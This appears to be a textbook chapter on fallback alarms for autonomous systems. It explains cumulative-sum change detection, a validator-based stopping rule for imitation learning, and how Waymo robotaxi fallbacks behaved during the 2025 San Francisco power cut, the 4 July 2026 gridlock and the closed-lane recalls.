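The aircraft controller that recovered from a stuck rudder began to update its model when predicted and measured accelerations differed too much. The same comparison can trigger a fallback. One large error may be noise, so many alarms accumulate errors over time. A simple version of the *cumulative sum*, a method from industrial quality control, works like this on the cart:

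1. Each second, a model predicts where the cart will be one second later, given its state and the command.
2. The sensors measure where it actually is. An error of more than 10 centimetres counts as a miss.
3. The score rises by one point after a miss and falls by one point otherwise, but never below zero.
4. When the score reaches a threshold $h$, the cart stops.

In symbols, $S_t=\max(0,\,S_{t-1}+x_t)$, where $x_t$ is $+1$ for a miss and $-1$ otherwise.

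Suppose a healthy cart misses 10% of the time, and a cart with a seized wheel misses 80% of the time. The table shows how the threshold affects false alarms and delay.

| Threshold $h$ | Average driving time to a false alarm | Average delay after the wheel seizes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 minutes | 2.8 seconds |
| 3 | 17 minutes | 4.5 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6 hours | 6.1 seconds |
| 5 | 23 hours | 7.8 seconds |
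| 6 | 8.6 days | 9.4 seconds |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about nine times rarer and adds less than two seconds of delay. With a threshold of 5 and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the damaged cart rolls almost 12 metres before the alarm. That may be fine on a wide pavement but not beside a busy road. A milder fault takes much longer to detect. If misses rise only to 30%, detection takes nearly five minutes at the same threshold.

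These figures assume misses are independent. On a real pavement, a patch of gravel might cause six misses in a row and stop a working cart every time it crosses that patch. The normal error rate also has to come from real runs. The Nashville speed-limit policy worked even though real traffic differed measurably from the simulation, so an alarm set to the simulator's error rate might have gone off constantly.

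On the blocked bridge, this alarm goes off too late. The van's simulator allows up to 14 minutes for a crossing, so an alarm that checks crossing times can't detect a problem until the fifteenth minute, when the van is already stuck. It also misses any change that the van never encounters, such as a faster tunnel it doesn't use.

### Stopping when plausible policies disagree

An alarm can go off earlier if it checks what the policy is about to do. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents such an alarm for *imitation learning*, in which a policy copies an expert's recorded actions.

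Suppose the van's policy copies a human driver who took the bridge on every recorded day, all of them ordinary. Both "always take the bridge" and "take the bridge unless police lights are flashing at the entrance" fit this log perfectly. On the morning of the crash, the van's camera shows flashing lights, and the two rules lead to different actions. The van can't tell from the log which rule the driver was following, so it stops before it reaches the bridge.

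The method has four steps:

1. Record the expert's states and actions in the training environment, and keep every candidate policy that matches all of them.
2. Choose one of these as the base policy.
3. Choose a few others as *validators*, using recordings of the same expert in the changed environment. These recordings need to show only the states, as dashcam footage does, and not the actions.
4. Run the base policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

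The expert's own policy is among the candidates that survive the first step, but nobody knows which one it is. The validators therefore have to disagree with the base policy at least as early as any other candidate would, on nearly all the recordings. A small set of validators is enough. If 19 validators and one other candidate, the challenger, are drawn at random from the same distribution over candidates, each of the 20 has the same chance of being first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger is strictly first at most one time in 20. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to turn this into a way of drawing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the expert's policy. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the trip or the number of candidates.

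### What the guarantee covers

Goel and colleagues prove that the policy is *complete*, meaning it rarely stops in the training environment, and *sound*, meaning that in the changed environment its cost up to the point where it stops is only slightly higher than the expert's. With $n$ recordings from each environment, the proven limits on the stopping rate and on the extra cost (as a share of the highest possible cost of a trip) both shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving them takes about four times as many recordings. Checking each step of the trip separately would also work, but the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the number of steps.

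Some experts vary their actions at random, so a single disagreement means little. For them, the alarm adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the action probabilities of the base policy and each validator:

$$d_H^2(p,q)=1-\sum_a\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}$$

If the base policy chooses the bridge with 90% probability and a validator chooses it with 50%, this distance is about 0.11. A threshold of 2 would stop the system after 19 such steps. Guarantees for these experts need far more data. In the basic version, halving the proven limits can take 32 times as many labelled recordings. Goel and colleagues show that any method of this kind needs at least eight times as many in the worst case.

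Unlike the guarantees for domain randomization, this one holds however much the dynamics change, but it requires recordings of an expert in the changed world. A company that moves its cars to a new city could collect these from dashcams, but there would be none in the first minutes after a lorry overturns. The basic version also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both places and that this policy is among the candidates. Goel and colleagues relax both assumptions, but the guarantee then weakens as the candidates fit the experts less well.

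### The cost in unfinished trips

A policy that always stops is sound but completes no trips. The guarantee limits how often the policy stops in the training environment, but not, in general, in the changed one. For example, if the driver's log covers only dry days, the rule "take the bridge unless it is raining" fits the log as well as the other rules do. If that rule becomes a validator, the van stops on every rainy morning, even though the driver would have crossed. Goel and colleagues can limit such stops only when the change in dynamics is also limited.

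The team tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander, using three validators and a simplified way of choosing them. The policy learned from 30 landings without wind, and the changed environment added wind and a stronger initial push. With a threshold of 2, the policy almost never handed over control in calm conditions but reliably did so in the wind. Raising the threshold reduced the handovers in the wind, and the average cost rose towards that of the policy without an alarm. This is the same trade-off as with the cart's alarm, but the test covered only one simple task.

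How costs are counted after a stop matters more for real vehicles. The basic definition of soundness counts no costs after the policy stops, so a van that stops in front of an ambulance causes no further cost. A second version counts costs to the end of the trip but assumes the expert takes over at once. In the lander test, the expert was always available.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from its driverless cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But robotaxis don't each have an expert on standby. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

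Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

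*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Dividing this number by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because cars may also have stopped elsewhere. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* says that they were once on hold for 53 minutes.

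Critics mostly blamed how Waymo ran the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that pausing in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a safe fallback if a human driver wouldn't do it. Smith also suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff released them mattered. A system that treats each car as a separate case can't easily find the right order.

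Lost connections may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. In an article reposted by Lightsource, a Waymo spokesperson said the effect on local connectivity delayed some confirmations, but Waymo's longer explanation mentions only the backlog.

### How a backlog forms

A rough calculation shows how quickly help can run out. Axios puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars; the other numbers here are invented. Suppose 30 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 60 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 4, so a capacity of 60 looks like more than enough.

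Now suppose the lights go out and each moving car asks for help every 10 minutes on average. At first the assistants get 100 requests a minute, and the queue grows until 400 cars are standing still. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the other 600 send 60 a minute, which is all the assistants can answer. Each request then keeps a car standing for nearly seven minutes on average.

Twice as many assistants could keep up with the 100 requests, but on ordinary days they would be busy only 14% of the time. The calculation also leaves out how the stopped cars affect traffic. On a crowded road, a few of them can start a jam that holds up the rest.

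### Gridlock on 4 July

On 4 July 2026, crowds came to see fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several of its vehicles.

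Many people in the area lost mobile service. Koopman told ABC7 that a robotaxi without a connection can't get help, and that even with one, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Waymo confirmed that some cars also ran out of battery and needed towing (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). A car can therefore wait for help only for a limited time, because its computers and sensors use power even when it stands still.

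Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Lurie wants Waymo to prove it can handle such events before deploying cars at them. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

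It is hard to tell how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber also blamed Waymo, but Uber is a competitor. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things". Waymo has not said how many cars were waiting for help and how many had no room to move. The December outage is clearer evidence that a fallback can block streets, since Waymo itself connects the delays to its confirmation requests.

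### Driving on when the car should stop

In 2026, several Waymo cars also made the opposite mistake, entering closed motorway lanes and continuing to drive. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers a first recall for this problem. The cars might fail to recognize a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 such entries on three dates: one on 11 April and five on 19 April in the Phoenix area, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay area. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they encounter the same lane closure.

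The problem continued in the autumn. Waymo updated its software on 6 November after at least eight more incidents, but within days three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways across the country. It filed two more recalls on 19 November, affecting all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

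One of these recalls concerns the closed lanes. Waymo said that these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy. The other concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The officer's instruction still applied during that time, so the car had to remember it. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

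In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a police vehicle zigzagging across a motorway to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan was confused at first but slowed down and stayed behind the police, while another car tried to pass. Hogan argues that driving depends on such social judgement as well as on fixed rules. Waymo says the recalls are standard steps in refining its technology and that its cars cause fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Even if they do, an average over many miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave in rare situations.

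A more sensitive alarm might have stopped some of these cars before they entered a closed lane. But it would also stop more cars in harmless situations, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is dangerous too. Setting the threshold requires estimating the risks of stopping and of continuing, and both depend on where the car is.

### What these incidents reveal about simulators

None of these incidents shows that a gap in a simulator caused the cars' behaviour. Waymo trains its cars on real driving as well as on simulations, including generated scenes of rare events. It didn't discuss training in its account of the power cut. Waymo had already designed a response to dark traffic lights, so they weren't new to the cars. The fault cited in the construction-zone recall could have come from the training data, hand-written priorities, or the system that interprets the camera images.

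Waymo has also been slow to release information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when state officials asked about the stalled cars at a January meeting, Waymo largely repeated its explanation about the backlog. The incidents are therefore better evidence about fallbacks than about sim-to-real transfer.

They do illustrate an interaction that a simulator could easily omit, which is that each car's request for help delays the answers to the others. A test that runs one car at a time, with an assistant who always answers promptly, can't produce a backlog, so every car could pass it and the fleet could still block a street.

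### When a whole fleet needs help at once

Companies can use averages to plan for problems that affect cars independently. If one car in a thousand needs help at any moment, a small team can serve a large fleet, and traffic can usually get around the stopped car. A structural change such as a power cut affects many cars at once, so their requests arrive together and the stopped cars are close together. Adding cars doesn't average out this risk, and it makes the backlog worse unless the company also adds assistants.

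The shared cause also makes the change easier to detect. A fleet of 1,000 carts with an alarm threshold of 5 would produce about 43 false alarms an hour. If those were independent, ten in the same minute would occur by chance less than once a century. An operator who sees ten can be fairly sure that something has changed for many carts at once, and can stop sending out new ones before the queue grows. Koopman's advice to suspend the service early amounts to a fallback for the whole fleet. Passengers lose trips, but the parked cars don't block ambulances. Waymo eventually paused its service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

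One answer can also serve many cars. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Like the traffic report in the bridge example, this gives the cars an observation they lacked, and it should reduce requests for help. But if a shared instruction is wrong, every car that follows it makes the same mistake. During the December outage, police directed traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions, and a car that crosses more decisively there may drive past an officer who is telling it to wait.
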